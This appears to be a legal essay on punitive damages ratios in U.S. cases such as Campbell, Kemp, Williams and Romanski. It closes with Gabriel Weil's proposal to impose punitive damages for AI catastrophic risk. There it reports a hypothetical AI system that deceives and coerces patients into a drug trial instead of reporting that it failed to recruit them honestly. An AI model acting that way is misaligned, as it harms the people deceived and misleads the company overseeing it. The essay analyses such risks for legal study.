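In *Campbell*, the U.S. Supreme Court had an estimate of p, the probability that the wrongdoing would be punished. The Utah courts had put it at one in 50,000, and State Farm did not contest that figure on appeal. State Farm told the Utah Supreme Court, as a sign of its innocence, that this was the only bad-faith action against it in 15 years, but a well-hidden scheme would also produce few lawsuits.

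The formula, applied mechanically to the Campbells' $1 million in compensatory damages, gives a total liability of $50 billion, all but $1 million of it punitive. State Farm's assets in 1995 were $54.75 billion and its surplus was $25 billion. One couple would have received most of the assets that, as Kennedy pointed out, State Farm's other customers relied on for payment of their claims. Under the same formula, the jury's $145 million punitive award would be correct if one victim in 146 recovered.

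The Utah court quoted *Gore* on injuries that are hard to detect and treated the figure as one reason among several for a high ratio, but it never proposed $50 billion. It was also following its own precedent from an earlier insurance case, where it had warned that a company able to predict both its chance of escape and the largest likely award "could carefully calculate the cost/benefit ratio of its wrongful conduct".

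The $50 billion figure is also wrong under the economists' own theory. The formula multiplies the harm in the case before the court, so it works only if the harm is similar in the cases that escape liability. The Campbells spent 18 months in fear of financial ruin, but a typical victim of State Farm's practices may have received slightly too little for a damaged car. If the average loss in the other 49,999 cases was $1,000, State Farm escaped paying for about $50 million of harm, much less than the jury's award. The Utah court also described the one-in-50,000 figure inconsistently, once as the chance of punishment and once as the chance of having to pay damages. The formula requires the chance of paying damages, which is presumably higher because many people who recover money from an insurer win no punitive damages.

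### Two passages in one opinion

The U.S. Supreme Court dismissed the argument as having "little to do with the actual harm sustained by the Campbells". Yet two pages earlier, under the same guidepost, Kennedy had cited *Gore*'s exception for hard-to-detect injuries. He did not reconcile the two passages.

The simplest explanation for why the exception did not help the Campbells is that their own injury was easy to see. On this reading, the exception covers plaintiffs like Gore, whose loss was hidden. But Gore had found his loss by the time he sued, and the jury valued it at $4,000. The obvious reason to award him more because the loss was hard to detect is that other buyers would not detect theirs, which is close to the argument Kennedy rejected.

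The ground may instead concern part of the plaintiff's own harm that compensation misses. Someone who has breathed toxic fumes may have damage that no doctor can yet find. Stevens mentioned hidden injuries in the same sentence as noneconomic harm that is difficult to value, and both can leave an award too low. Krauss describes a similar practice in older English and American law, where courts awarded symbolic sums for real but unknowable harm, such as when a slandered man could not prove how much business he had lost. This reading resolves the conflict, but it leaves deterrence out of the ground, which is hard to reconcile with Souter's explanation in *Exxon*.

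In *The Supreme Court's Recent Bombshell Punitive Damages Decision*, Sebok (2003) thought the Court would no longer let juries punish a company for being bad in general, and that lawyers would find it harder to ask for an award that would "send a message" about its conduct elsewhere. If he was right, courts should not use a multiplier based on other people's cases. But Kennedy still named deterrence as one of the two aims of punitive damages.

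The most convincing explanation concerns the evidence. Kennedy objected mainly to evidence about unrelated claims and accepted that similar conduct could count, so an estimate of p limited to the same wrong in the same state might have fared better. Because the Campbells could not point to testimony about harm to other people in Utah, he also inferred that the harm to the state's population was minor. That inference is harder to defend, since such testimony is likely to be lacking when a company hides its wrongs well.

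According to the law firm Butler's *Piece of Mind* (2005), when the case returned to Utah, the state court went to great lengths to justify the largest award it thought could survive. The court's ratio of nine to one is what the formula gives when the chance of liability is one in ten. Three years earlier, the same court had accepted a chance of one in 50,000.

### A game show on the telephone bill

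In *Kemp v. American Telephone & Telegraph Company* (2004), the Eleventh Circuit considered a small loss that a company had disguised. From 1990 to 1992, Teleline ran a telephone version of the television show *Let's Make a Deal*. Callers paid $3.88 a minute to guess which door hid a prize, and their odds of winning the $2,000 prize were about 1 in 2,700. The game was an illegal lottery under Georgia law. AT&T carried the calls and billed the callers in return for 6 percent of the fees it collected. Its bills listed the game charges among ordinary long-distance calls under the heading "direct dialed calls".

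Felix Kemp was billed for a game his grandson had played. When he asked about the charges, a representative of the local telephone company falsely told him that he would lose his service if he did not pay. He paid, and later sued.

Kemp had noticed the charges, so his injury was not hidden in the way that Gore's was, but the bill hid the fact that he did not have to pay them. A group of state attorneys general had asked AT&T to list such charges separately and to tell customers that they could dispute them without losing their service. AT&T refused, saying that this would "likely encourage unjustified non-payment". It also erased the charges for customers who complained enough, which must have removed some of the people most likely to sue.

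The jury awarded Kemp $115.05, tripled under federal and state racketeering laws, and $1 million in punitive damages. Judge Barkett wrote that nine times his loss, or about $1,000, would neither punish nor deter a company of AT&T's size. She relied on *Gore*'s first ground for a higher ratio, an egregious act that does little economic damage, because AT&T had acted deceitfully and repeatedly and had targeted vulnerable customers. She did not mention hidden injuries. She still found $1 million excessive and ordered it reduced to $250,000, reasoning that a smaller sum would not deter AT&T and a larger one would be a windfall. The reduced award was more than 2,100 times Kemp's loss, or about 724 times the tripled sum.

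Barkett admitted that no algorithm could yield a precise figure, and she justified hers by the company's size. Polinsky and Shavell reject that reason, but their own formula supports the award better than size does. AT&T collected $287,360.59 from callers in Georgia. If each lost as much as Kemp, there were about 2,500 of them, and if only Kemp recovered, the formula puts AT&T's total liability at the whole $287,360.59. Barkett's figure is 87 percent of that amount and far more than AT&T's commission of about $17,000.

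She cited the total collected only when discussing reprehensibility, as evidence of "large-scale corporate malfeasance". The jury had compensated only Kemp. Three years later, the central question in a cigarette case was whether a court could take other customers' losses into account in this way.

### Philip Morris v. Williams

Jesse Williams smoked three packs of Marlboros a day for most of his life and died of lung cancer. His widow sued Philip Morris in Oregon, and the jury found that the company had knowingly led him to believe that smoking was safe. It awarded about $821,000 in compensation for the deceit and $79.5 million in punitive damages, a ratio of roughly 97 to 1. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $32 million, but the state's higher courts restored the full amount.

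The widow's lawyer had asked the jurors to think about how many other Jesse Williamses there had been in Oregon over the past 40 years. He told them that cigarettes would kill ten people in every hundred and that Marlboro had a third of the market. Philip Morris asked the judge to tell the jury not to punish it for harm to other smokers, who could bring their own lawsuits, but the judge refused.

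In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the company. Justice Breyer wrote for the five-justice majority that the Due Process Clause forbids a state to use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring "strangers to the litigation". He reasoned that the defendant has no proper chance to defend itself against such a charge, for instance by showing that another smoker knew the dangers, and that the jury has to guess how many other victims there were and how badly they were hurt. He added that the potential harm courts compare with an award is harm that might have happened to the plaintiff.

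But he allowed a plaintiff to show harm to others as evidence of reprehensibility, because conduct that risks harm to many people is probably worse than conduct that risks harm to a few. The jury may consider that harm in judging how blameworthy the defendant was, but may not punish the defendant directly for it. If there is a significant risk that jurors will confuse the two, a court must protect against it when a party asks. The justices sent the case back without deciding whether a ratio of 97 to 1 was too high.

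The Oregon Supreme Court had already called it unworkable to let jurors consider harm to others but not punish for it, saying that if a jury cannot punish for conduct, it is hard to see why it may consider it. Breyer answered with an analogy to repeat offenders. A court gives a burglar with a record a longer sentence for the latest burglary, but does not punish him again for the earlier ones. Stevens, who had written *Gore*, replied in dissent that the distinction "eludes me". He thought that a jury that raises an award because the defendant injured third parties is punishing the defendant for those injuries. He compared a murderer whose bomb also injures dozens of bystanders, who deserves a heavier punishment than one who harms only his victim. Ginsburg could not work out what use jurors were supposed to make of harm to others under the instruction Philip Morris had requested, which told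 them to consider that harm but not to punish for it.

The dissenters were right that a verdict will rarely reveal whether a jury used harm to others to judge the company's blame or punished the company directly for that harm. The rule still has some effect on the trial. Jurors judging blame can conclude that a company behaved worse than they had supposed, but they have no reason to count victims and multiply. The lawyer's remarks about ten in every hundred and a third of the market invited jurors to do that.

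### The multiplier after Williams

The rule matters for the multiplier because the punitive part of the formula equals the harm in cases where the defendant escapes liability. If one victim in ten recovers damages and each lost $5,000, the formula adds $45,000, which is what the other nine lost. A jury that awarded the $45,000 for that reason would be punishing the defendant for injuring nine people who are not parties to the suit.

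The multiplier can also be described without reference to harm to other people. Suppose someone defrauds one woman once, with a nine-in-ten chance that she will never find out. Nobody else has suffered, yet the defendant's expected liability equals her loss only if total liability is ten times that loss. On this view, the extra damages punish the wrong done to the plaintiff, in an amount that reflects the odds of detection when the defendant acted. Breyer did not address this argument. The following year, Souter, who had joined Breyer's opinion, listed low odds of detection among the reasons for a heavier award.

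With a repeat offender, however, the odds usually have to be estimated by counting the victims who did not recover. A lawyer trying to prove those odds would need the kind of evidence about strangers that worried Breyer, and the defendant could demand an instruction limiting its use. A judge reviewing the award could make the estimate instead, which would avoid confusing the jury, but the defendant still could not contest each stranger's claim.

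The formula also becomes inaccurate if victims who seemed to have given up later sue. News of a large verdict may prompt some of them to do so. If all ten victims in the example each won $50,000 in total, the defendant would pay $500,000 for $50,000 of harm. Kennedy had warned in *Campbell* about repeated punishment for the same conduct. Courts could reduce the problem by subtracting earlier punitive awards from later ones, but the first plaintiff would then receive far more than the rest.

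The argument for multiplying damages when injuries go undetected does not cover harm that never happened, because avoiding an accident is different from escaping liability for one. Suppose a careless act has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 million of damage, and the person responsible would certainly have to pay. The expected liability is then $10,000, the same as the expected harm, so no multiplier is needed, provided the person could actually pay $10 million. *Williams* allows juries to consider such risks when they judge blame. Breyer wrote that a lawyer may argue that conduct that hurt nobody else "nonetheless posed a grave risk to the public", but he did not say how much that could add to an award.

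## How high awards go when the ratio gives way

*Gore* also allows a higher ratio where noneconomic harm is hard to value. One of the largest awards on this ground came from a case that began with a five-cent token.

### Five cents in a slot machine

Romanski, who was 72, found the token in the tray of a slot machine at a Detroit casino and played it. The casino had a policy against "slot-walking", or picking up tokens that other players had left behind, but it knew its customers had not been told about it. Four security staff surrounded her. One of them, Brown, held a state licence that gave her police powers of arrest on the premises. The staff took Romanski to a windowless room, told her she had committed a crime, photographed her and reported her to the state police. When she needed the toilet, Brown stood guard outside the stall. The casino then cancelled her $9 lunch ticket and made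 her leave in humid heat of over 90 degrees.

In *Romanski v. Detroit Entertainment*, the jury awarded the plaintiff $9.05 for the token and the lunch, $270 for her distress, and $875,000 in punitive damages, a ratio of 3,135 to 1. On appeal in 2005, the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan and three neighbouring states, said the U.S. Supreme Court's ratio cases were "of limited relevance" because they had involved substantial compensation (opinion on Justia). The judges acknowledged that the exception allowing higher ratios was dicta, but called it "weighty" dicta.

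The judges in Romanski's case set the ratio aside and compared her award with others in civil rights cases, which they admitted was "necessarily unscientific". The Second Circuit had allowed $75,000 against an officer for malicious prosecution and the same sum against another officer for severely beating a woman. The Eighth Circuit had allowed $70,000 against a bail bondsman who caused a wrongful arrest. The judges thought that all these victims had suffered more than Romanski, yet they let her have $600,000, eight times the highest of those awards. Their main reason was that the other defendants were individuals, while the casino took in nearly $1 million a day, which made the award about 60 percent of one day's takings.

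Goldman and Levin, in *State Farm at Three* (2006), called this an error. Under *Campbell*, a defendant's wealth cannot justify an otherwise excessive award. In the one corporate case the Sixth Circuit relied on, Wal-Mart had a pregnant shopper jailed and tried over a telephone she had not stolen. The compensation was $200,000, so the $600,000 punitive award was only three times the loss. Goldman and Levin both worked for Mayer Brown, which had represented BMW in *Gore*, but they had a point about the comparison, because the Sixth Circuit borrowed the sum from the Wal-Mart case and ignored the ratio.

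Kennedy's point in *Campbell*, that compensation for distress may already contain some punishment, hardly applies to Romanski, because $270 is too small to contain much punishment.

Jurors can also make the opposite mistake and put compensation into the punitive award. In a 2005 false imprisonment case against the city of Philadelphia, a jury awarded $3,075 in compensation and $500,000 in punitive damages. The judge assumed that the $3,075 covered only out-of-pocket expenses, treated $100,000 of the punitive award as payment for distress, and allowed $200,000 more as punishment. Goldman and Levin saw no basis for this in the record. Both the judge and Kennedy were guessing at what a jury had in mind.

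### A disputed loan

The harm in the Fourth Circuit's *Saunders v. Branch Banking and Trust* (2008) was mostly financial. The bank failed to enter Saunders' loan in its books and repeatedly told him that he owed nothing. When it noticed the mistake, it demanded the full balance and, by his account, late fees and penalties. He disputed the debt, but the bank reported it to the credit agencies without mentioning the dispute, and his credit score fell so far that he could not get a new loan at a good rate.

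The jury awarded him $1,000, the most that the Fair Credit Reporting Act allows in place of proven losses, and $80,000 in punitive damages. The bank asked the Fourth Circuit to reduce the punitive damages to $4,000. The court refused because so small a sum would have little effect on a company worth $3.2 billion. It added that other courts had allowed punitive awards of $100,000 to $400,000 in credit-reporting cases, and that the bank could not name a recent case in which a court had found an award as low as $80,000 unconstitutional.

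The judges called the bank's conduct "not extraordinarily blameworthy" and found no malice and no pattern of misconduct. Yet they justified the high ratio on a ground that, in *Gore*, requires "a particularly egregious act". They quoted only the end of Stevens's sentence, about a small amount of economic damages, and replaced the beginning with "reprehensible conduct". Lionel Simon's award had been limited to ten times his loss because of the requirement they left out, but Saunders received 80 times his $1,000 for conduct that was arguably no worse. The $1,000 was also a statutory maximum and did not measure his loss from the bad credit report, which is a better reason for distrusting the ratio than the one the court gave.

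### Enlarging the denominator

A court can uphold a large award on a small loss without using the exception if it lowers the ratio by counting something besides the loss. The Seventh Circuit did this in the bodybuilding supplement case by adding the defendants' profits.

In the Third Circuit's *Willow Inn, Inc. v. Public Service Mutual Insurance Company* (2005), the extra item was the plaintiff's legal bill. In June 1998 a tornado damaged the Willow Inn, a family-run bar and restaurant in Pennsylvania. The insurer's own adjuster agreed with the owners' adjuster on a loss of $126,810, but the insurer rejected the figure and resisted an appraisal for eight months. The appraiser set the amount at $117,000, and the insurer finished paying it more than two years after the storm. It never paid $2,000 that the policy promised for preparing the claim.

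By the time of the lawsuit, the insurer owed only the $2,000. The trial judge awarded that sum, $150,000 in punitive damages, and $135,447 in legal fees and costs under a Pennsylvania statute on insurers' bad faith. The insurer argued that punitive damages could not exceed nine times the $2,000, or $18,000. The Third Circuit called the $2,000 a "red herring" because it had little to do with the two years of delay, and compared the punitive damages with the fees and costs instead. This lowered the ratio from 75 to 1 to about 1.1 to 1.

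The judges admitted that it was "something of a stretch" to say that the insurer had inflicted the legal fees on the inn. But they worried that the statute would be useless unless they counted the fees, because an insurer could delay for years, pay just before the lawsuit and owe almost nothing. Counting them has an odd but possibly useful effect, since an insurer that fights every point raises the other side's fees and therefore the limit on the punitive damages it can owe. The method works only where a law makes the loser pay the winner's lawyer, so the Jacques could not have used it. The Fourth Circuit could have considered it in *Saunders*, since the credit-reporting statute provides for legal fees, but it compared the punitive award with the $1,000 alone.

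West Virginia has a similar rule for some consumer cases. In a case about the lender Quicken Loans, a judge on the state's Supreme Court of Appeals wrote separately to criticize what the judge called "the analytical cracks" in the rule.

Courts can also consider what might have happened to the plaintiff. In 2003 a Georgia appeals court upheld $200,000 in punitive damages against a drunk driver who caused $8,801 in losses, because the victim could have died. A dissenting judge objected that almost any physical injury could have been fatal. Two years later a Wisconsin court upheld $225,000 in punitive damages in another drunk-driving case with $2,000 in compensatory damages, attributing the low compensation to the victim's "good luck". A Texas court rejected this reasoning for a motocross rider with $1,000 in compensatory damages, although another rider had been hurt much worse, and cut his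 punitive award from $75,000 to $9,000.

Two cases about used vehicles show that it may make little difference to the award whether a court counts the harm a defect could have caused. In Missouri, a buyer named Krysa won $18,450 in compensation and $500,000 in punitive damages over a defective truck. The appeals court upheld the award partly because the truck had posed a serious safety risk. In *Adeli v. Silverstar Automotive*, a dealer sold a Ferrari without disclosing that a certified Ferrari dealership had recommended repairs to its exhaust headers. The buyer smelled fuel on the drive home, and a garage found a leak. He won $20,201 in compensation and $5.8 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $500,000. The buyer argued that he could have died in an explosion or from carbon monoxide. According to Mayer Brown's *Eighth Circuit Okays 25:1 Ratio In Fraud Case* (2020),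 the Eighth Circuit held that such harm was theoretically possible but that the evidence did not show a "reasonable likelihood" of it. The court compared the punitive award with the $20,201 alone, found a ratio of 25 to 1, and still upheld the $500,000.

### The awards side by side

The main awards, in order of compensation, are below. Where several plaintiffs or defendants were involved, the figures are for each one.

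| Case | Compensation | Punitive damages at trial | Punitive damages allowed | Final ratio | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ASARCO* | $1 | $868,750 | $300,000 | 300,000 to 1 | Statutory cap |
| *Abner* | $1 | $125,000 | $125,000 | 125,000 to 1 | Statutory cap |
| *JCB* (trespass) | $1 | $1,087,500 | $108,750 | 108,750 to 1 | Nominal damages |
| *Jacque* | $1 | $100,000 | $100,000 | 100,000 to 1 | Nominal damages |
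| *Mendez* | $2 | $250,000 | $5,000 | 2,500 to 1 | Nominal damages |
| *Williams v. Kaufman County* | $100 | $15,000 | $15,000 | 150 to 1 | Nominal damages |
| *Kemp* | $115.05 | $1 million | $250,000 | 2,173 to 1 | Egregious act, small loss |
| *Romanski* | $279.05 | $875,000 | $600,000 | 2,150 to 1 | Harm hard to value |
| *Saunders* | $1,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 | 80 to 1 | Small award |
| *Willow Inn* | $2,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 | 75 to 1, or 1.1 to 1 | Legal fees counted |
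| *Curry* | $2,500 | $300,000 | $300,000 | 120 to 1, or below 1 to 1 | Profits counted |
| *Gore* | $4,000 | $4 million | $50,000 | 12.5 to 1 | Comparison with an earlier case |
| *Mathias* | $5,000 | $186,000 | $186,000 | 37.2 to 1 | Small, hidden and hard to value |
| *Simon* | $5,000 | $1.7 million | $50,000 | 10 to 1 | Exception refused |
| *Hamlin* | $6,000 | $175,000 | $175,000 | 29 to 1 | Small award |
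| *Adeli* | $20,201 | $5.8 million | $500,000 | 25 to 1 | Small loss, deliberate fraud |
| *Saccameno* | $82,000 | $3 million | $582,000 | 7 to 1 | Exception refused |
| *Trebelhorn* | about $296,000 | $10 million | $2.66 million | 9 to 1 | Single-digit limit applied |
| *Campbell* | $1 million | $145 million | $9.02 million | 9 to 1 | Single-digit limit applied |

In the first 16 rows, down to *Adeli*, the final ratios run from 10 to 1 up to 300,000 to 1, a 30,000-fold range. The punitive awards allowed run from $5,000 to $600,000, only a 120-fold range. Courts that allowed these high ratios evidently still had a rough idea of how many dollars were enough. That amount seems to depend more on the defendant than on the loss. The law officers in *Mendez* and *Williams* owed $5,000 and $15,000 per plaintiff, while no business in the table owed less than $50,000.

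The exception therefore gives plaintiffs very high ratios but modest sums. The multimillion-dollar awards at the bottom of the table come from applying the ordinary rule to larger losses. Because awards under the exception are modest, they may deter large companies less than the judges who approved them expected. The $80,000 award in *Saunders*, for example, was one forty-thousandth of the bank's net worth.

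### Larger sums and recent cases

The clearest exceptions to this pattern are the $10 million award in *TXO* and the $4.35 million that the Eleventh Circuit allowed on a loss of $47,000 in *Johansen v. Combustion Engineering* (1999), both of which came before *Campbell*. In a 2007 case the Third Circuit upheld $4.5 million in punitive damages against an insurer although it had thrown out the compensatory award. Troutman's *Bad Faith*, a law firm's summary, explains that the court used $1.1 million in legal fees as the denominator, which produced a ratio of 4.09 to 1. Counting fees in the denominator can thus support a far larger award than any in the table that relied on the exception.

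Recent verdicts suggest that juries would often set higher ratios than judges allow. Early in 2026 a federal jury awarded a dismissed employee $75,000 for noneconomic harm and $5 million in punitive damages, about 67 times as much. *When does $5,000,000 not equal $5,000,000?* (Ohio Employer Law Blog, 2026), written by a management-side lawyer before any court had reviewed the punitive award, predicted that it "will never last". The table supports this prediction, since no court there allowed a double-digit ratio on a loss that large.

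The Third Circuit's 2026 decision on "exceedingly reprehensible" conduct concerned Holmes, a Black employee of AHOM. The company had tolerated racial slurs and references to the Ku Klux Klan from the person responsible for preventing harassment. The jury awarded $500,000 in compensation and $20 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $1 million, and the appeals court raised it to $2 million. A post on the Ohio Employer Law Blog calculated that this was 0.4% of a year's revenue and called it "a line item". A defence lawyer thought the award was too small to deter.

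A single-digit ratio can still produce a very large award when compensation is large. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that in April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld $56 million in punitive damages against Philip Morris on $8 million in compensation, in a case where the jury had awarded $1 billion.

According to Mealey's *Panel Affirms $475K Punitive Award For Smoker's Estate Despite Ratio Arguments* (2025), a Florida appeals court affirmed $475,000 in punitive damages against a tobacco company. That was 11 times the compensation, which must therefore have been about $43,000. The punitive award is well within the range of those in the table.

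### What the surveys found

Selected cases can mislead, but several systematic counts exist. Goldman and Levin collected 199 decisions from the three years after *Campbell* in which a party had challenged a punitive award as unconstitutionally large. In 40 of them the compensation was $25,000 or less. Courts upheld a ratio of at least ten to one in 15 of the 40, and in nine more they cut the award but left the ratio in double digits or higher. The compensation was no more than $12,000 in all of these 24 cases except Krysa's truck case.

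The authors concluded that most surviving double-digit ratios involved small economic awards or injuries that were hard to detect or quantify. Their count supports the first point better than the second, because it sorts the cases by the size of the compensation, not by the judges' reasons. They had defended companies against such awards, but they listed every decision with its figures, so readers can check the result. Their list of cases with $25,000 or less in compensation also supports the pattern in the table, since the largest punitive award approved in those cases was the $600,000 in Romanski.

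McMichael (2013), in *Constitutional Limitations on Punitive Damages*, studied trial verdicts instead of reviewed awards. He used government surveys of state courts in large counties, covering 7,793 trials in 2001 and 7,482 in 2005, two years before and two years after *Campbell*. Among cases with both compensatory and punitive damages, nine of 207 had ratios above single digits in 2001 and six of 158 did in 2005, a difference that could easily be chance. With so few high ratios in either year, the test might have missed a real change. The median ratio rose from 0.62 to 1, so there was no sign that ordinary awards had shrunk.

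Both findings can be true, because juries may largely ignore the single-digit presumption while the judges who review their awards enforce it. McMichael also summarised work by Alison Del Rossi and W. Kip Viscusi, who found that the median ratio for awards above $100 million fell from about 12 before *Campbell* to about two afterwards. Awards of that size are the most likely to be appealed.

It is unclear whether awards have become more predictable. Hines and Hines (2015), in *Constitutional Constraints on Punitive Damages*, coded 507 cases and found that courts across the country review awards in much the same way, but could not say whether the results had become more consistent. McMichael (2022) examined 167 awards above $100 million and concluded that their size was about as predictable as deaths from catastrophic floods. Awards in small-loss cases at least have a rough upper limit, but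 a plaintiff in Saunders's position could reasonably have expected anything from $4,000 to $400,000.

### Where "small" ends

By Goldman and Levin's figures, the practical limit of a small loss is around $12,000. The compensation in *Krysa* ($18,450) and *Adeli* ($20,201) suggests that the limit can reach $20,000 where the defendant committed a deliberate fraud. Above that, high ratios become rare. In 2006 an Illinois appeals court declined to follow *Mathias* and refused to allow $500,000 in punitive damages to a customer who had won $25,000 in compensation from a bank. Goldman and Levin found only two courts that had allowed a double-digit ratio on compensation between $25,000 and $100,000. Between $100,000 and $499,999, they found four such ratios in 67 decisions.

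A loss below $12,000 does not guarantee a high ratio either. An Alabama federal court cut a trucking company's award from $1.3 million to $17,923, four times its loss of $4,481. A Texas court approved a cut from $200,000 to $22,722, three times a loss of $7,574. Yet the Idaho Supreme Court let a plaintiff keep $300,000 from an insurer on a loss of $735. A small loss seems to be necessary for a high ratio, but whether a court allows one also depends on how it views the defendant's conduct and how strictly it reads *Campbell*.

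Judges also need a way to tell what counts as egregious, which is harder when the wrong is new. In May 2025 a jury ordered NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, to pay WhatsApp $167,254,000 in punitive damages. NSO had exploited a flaw in the app to install spyware on the phones of about 1,400 users (SecurityWeek, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*, 2025). That October the trial judge reduced the punitive damages to $4,002,471 (MLex, *US judge issues permanent injunction against NSO, cuts damages in spyware case*, 2025), which is nine times the compensatory award of $444,719. Most courts would consider a loss of $444,719 far too large to count as small.

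The judge, however, gave a different reason. There had "simply not yet been enough cases" of unlawful surveillance in the smartphone era, she wrote, for her to call NSO's conduct particularly egregious (Dawn, 2025). She added that other courts might later do so and allow a ratio above nine to one, according to CyberScoop. The Sixth Circuit had faced a similar lack of cases in *Romanski*, where it could find no reviewed punitive award for an unlawful arrest alone. It turned to the closest cases instead and allowed a ratio of more than 2,000 to 1.

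## AI near-misses and the damages proposed for them

Having to pay for the damage it causes gives a company good reason to take care, but that reason weakens once the possible damage exceeds what the company owns. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets trains an AI system that has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone alive. At $10 million for each of 8 billion lives, the expected harm is $80 billion. Even if a court could still hear the case, the developer could lose only its $50 billion, so its expected liability would be $50,000.

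Gabriel Weil, a professor at Touro Law, has proposed using punitive damages to close this gap. His *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. He would "pull forward" liability for them into lawsuits over smaller harms, so that a developer sued over a minor accident would also pay for having risked a catastrophe.

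### Paying for a risk through a smaller case

In a 2024 commentary for LawAI, a legal research institute, Weil distinguished insurable risks from uninsurable ones. Ordinary compensation can make a developer pay for insurable risks. Uninsurable risks involve harm so large that a judgment would bankrupt the developer, or that no working legal system would remain to enforce it. He concluded that holding developers responsible for uninsurable risks will require courts or legislatures to charge them indirectly.

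In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives the example of a company that tells an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough people honestly and, instead of reporting this, deceives and coerces patients into taking part. Some of them fall ill and sue. Weil thinks the public "got lucky" because the system revealed that it was misaligned (pursuing its task in ways its makers did not intend) before it could do something much worse.

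Weil calls such incidents near-misses. They resemble the drunk driver's safe journey, except that somebody has been hurt and can sue. He would add punitive damages only when the injury an AI system causes is correlated with the uninsurable risk, where the precautions that prevent the small harm would also tend to prevent the large one. His proposal differs from the detection multiplier, which makes up for past harm that went unpunished.

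### The formula

Weil would calculate one plaintiff's punitive damages as S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA). He does not set a dollar value for human extinction, so the figures in the last column are illustrative.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| N | Expected harm from catastrophes that nobody could pay for | $80 billion |
| CP | The plaintiff's own compensatory damages | $5,000 |
| CT | All the harm the system is expected to do that the developer could pay for | $500,000 |
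| EP | How strongly the uninsurable risk falls when precautions reduce this plaintiff's expected injury | 1 |
| EA | The average of that figure across all the harms in CT | 1 |
| S | The plaintiff's punitive damages | $800 million |

The plaintiff's $5,000 loss is one percent of the total compensable harm (CT), so the plaintiff receives one percent of the $80 billion N, or $800 million. The ratio of punitive to compensatory damages is 160,000 to 1. Whenever the elasticities are equal, this ratio is N divided by CT, so it rises as the system does less compensable harm. If the $5,000 injury were the only one, the plaintiff would receive all $80 billion, or 16 million times the loss.

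EP and EA are elasticities, which measure how much one quantity changes when another does. If a precaution that halves a plaintiff's expected injury also halves the uninsurable risk, the elasticity is 1. If it reduces that risk by only 10 percent, the elasticity is 0.2.

Suppose half of the $500,000 fell on patients the system deceived, and half on patients who received the wrong dose because of an arithmetic error. Stopping the deception would greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe, so its elasticity is 1. Correcting the arithmetic would reduce it only slightly, so its elasticity is 0.2, and the average is 0.6. A deceived patient with a $5,000 loss would then receive about $1.33 billion, and a patient with the wrong dose and the same loss would receive about $267 million. The total is still $80 billion, because the elasticities only determine how the plaintiffs divide it.

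Weil points out that a developer who prevented some small injuries without making a catastrophe less likely would save on compensation but not on punitive damages, since the remaining plaintiffs would share the same N. A developer who reduced N would pay less even if the number of small injuries stayed the same.

Weil defines CT as expected harm, but he suggests that a court could simply add up the harm the system has done, since the developer would presumably withdraw it after the first sign of misalignment. The two methods give different results. Suppose the system had a 50 percent chance of injuring patients and the injuries would come to $500,000, making the expected harm $250,000. Dividing by $250,000 produces punitive damages of $160 billion half the time, which averages out at the intended $80 billion. Dividing by $500,000 produces $80 billion half the time, an average of only $40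 billion. Weil wants developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause, so courts would have to use expected harm.

### Estimating the risk of a catastrophe

Juries already estimate a plaintiff's losses, but they have no experience estimating N. Weil suggests using model evaluations, which are tests of what an AI system can do and tends to do. For each route to a catastrophe, one set of tests would estimate the probability that the system is capable of following it, and another would estimate the probability that a capable system would do so. If each probability were one in a thousand, that route would carry a one-in-a-million risk. Adding up the expected harm from the routes tested gives a minimum for N, because the testers may have missed others.

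Weil would base N on what the developer knew or should have known when it decided to train or deploy the system. An injury may help evaluators choose which routes to examine, but they should not raise their estimates because it happened. He accepts that there may be no single correct figure and would let the jury choose any figure that a reasonable person could have reached.

Estimates of N could vary widely, because evaluators who run a system a few thousand times cannot directly measure the probability of an event that happens once in a million runs and have to infer it from other behaviour. If one expert put the risk at one in a million and another at one in 100,000, N would be $80 billion on the first estimate and $800 billion on the second.

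### Concessions and objections

Weil acknowledges that his proposal would change the law. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he writes that current law falls short because it requires provable negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. He is highly confident in this description but calls his remedies "much more controversial", although he attributes most of the objections to doubts about catastrophic risk or about the politics.

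To remove the first limit, Weil would apply strict liability, under which a defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares AI developers with people who use dynamite or keep a pet tiger, to whom the law already applies this rule.

The second limit is harder to remove. Courts now award punitive damages for malice, recklessness or similarly bad conduct, and Weil writes that his version would have to be available without malice or recklessness. In his clinical trial example, he assumes that the company believed its system was aligned, since it would not otherwise have deployed it. The company may have been mistaken or merely careless, but it would still owe $80 billion. This makes sense if the purpose is to make developers bear the cost of the risks they create, but it drops the requirement of blame that punitive damages have depended on.

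Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, writes that basing punitive damages on a catastrophe that did not happen is unprecedented and may violate the Due Process Clause, and cites Weil's own draft on the point. He adds that harms correlated with uninsurable risks may be hard to find. He also doubts that the awards would make developers more careful, because a large verdict in one case is an "oblique and noisy signal" of what they should have done differently.

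Trout would prefer the government to insure developers against the largest losses and charge premiums based on risk. The government would still have to estimate something like N to set those premiums. But it could collect them from every developer every year, without waiting for an accident and a plaintiff.

The need for an accident is the weakest part of Weil's scheme, as he admits. In a blog post for LawAI, he wrote that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots, his term for small failures that reveal a larger danger. Nobody has a reason to sue over a system that behaves well until it causes a catastrophe. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he also agreed that developers might learn to eliminate the warning shots without doing much about the underlying danger. He would address this by giving heavy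 weight to the elasticities, but they only divide N among the plaintiffs, so they have no effect on a developer that has suppressed every small failure and has no plaintiffs.

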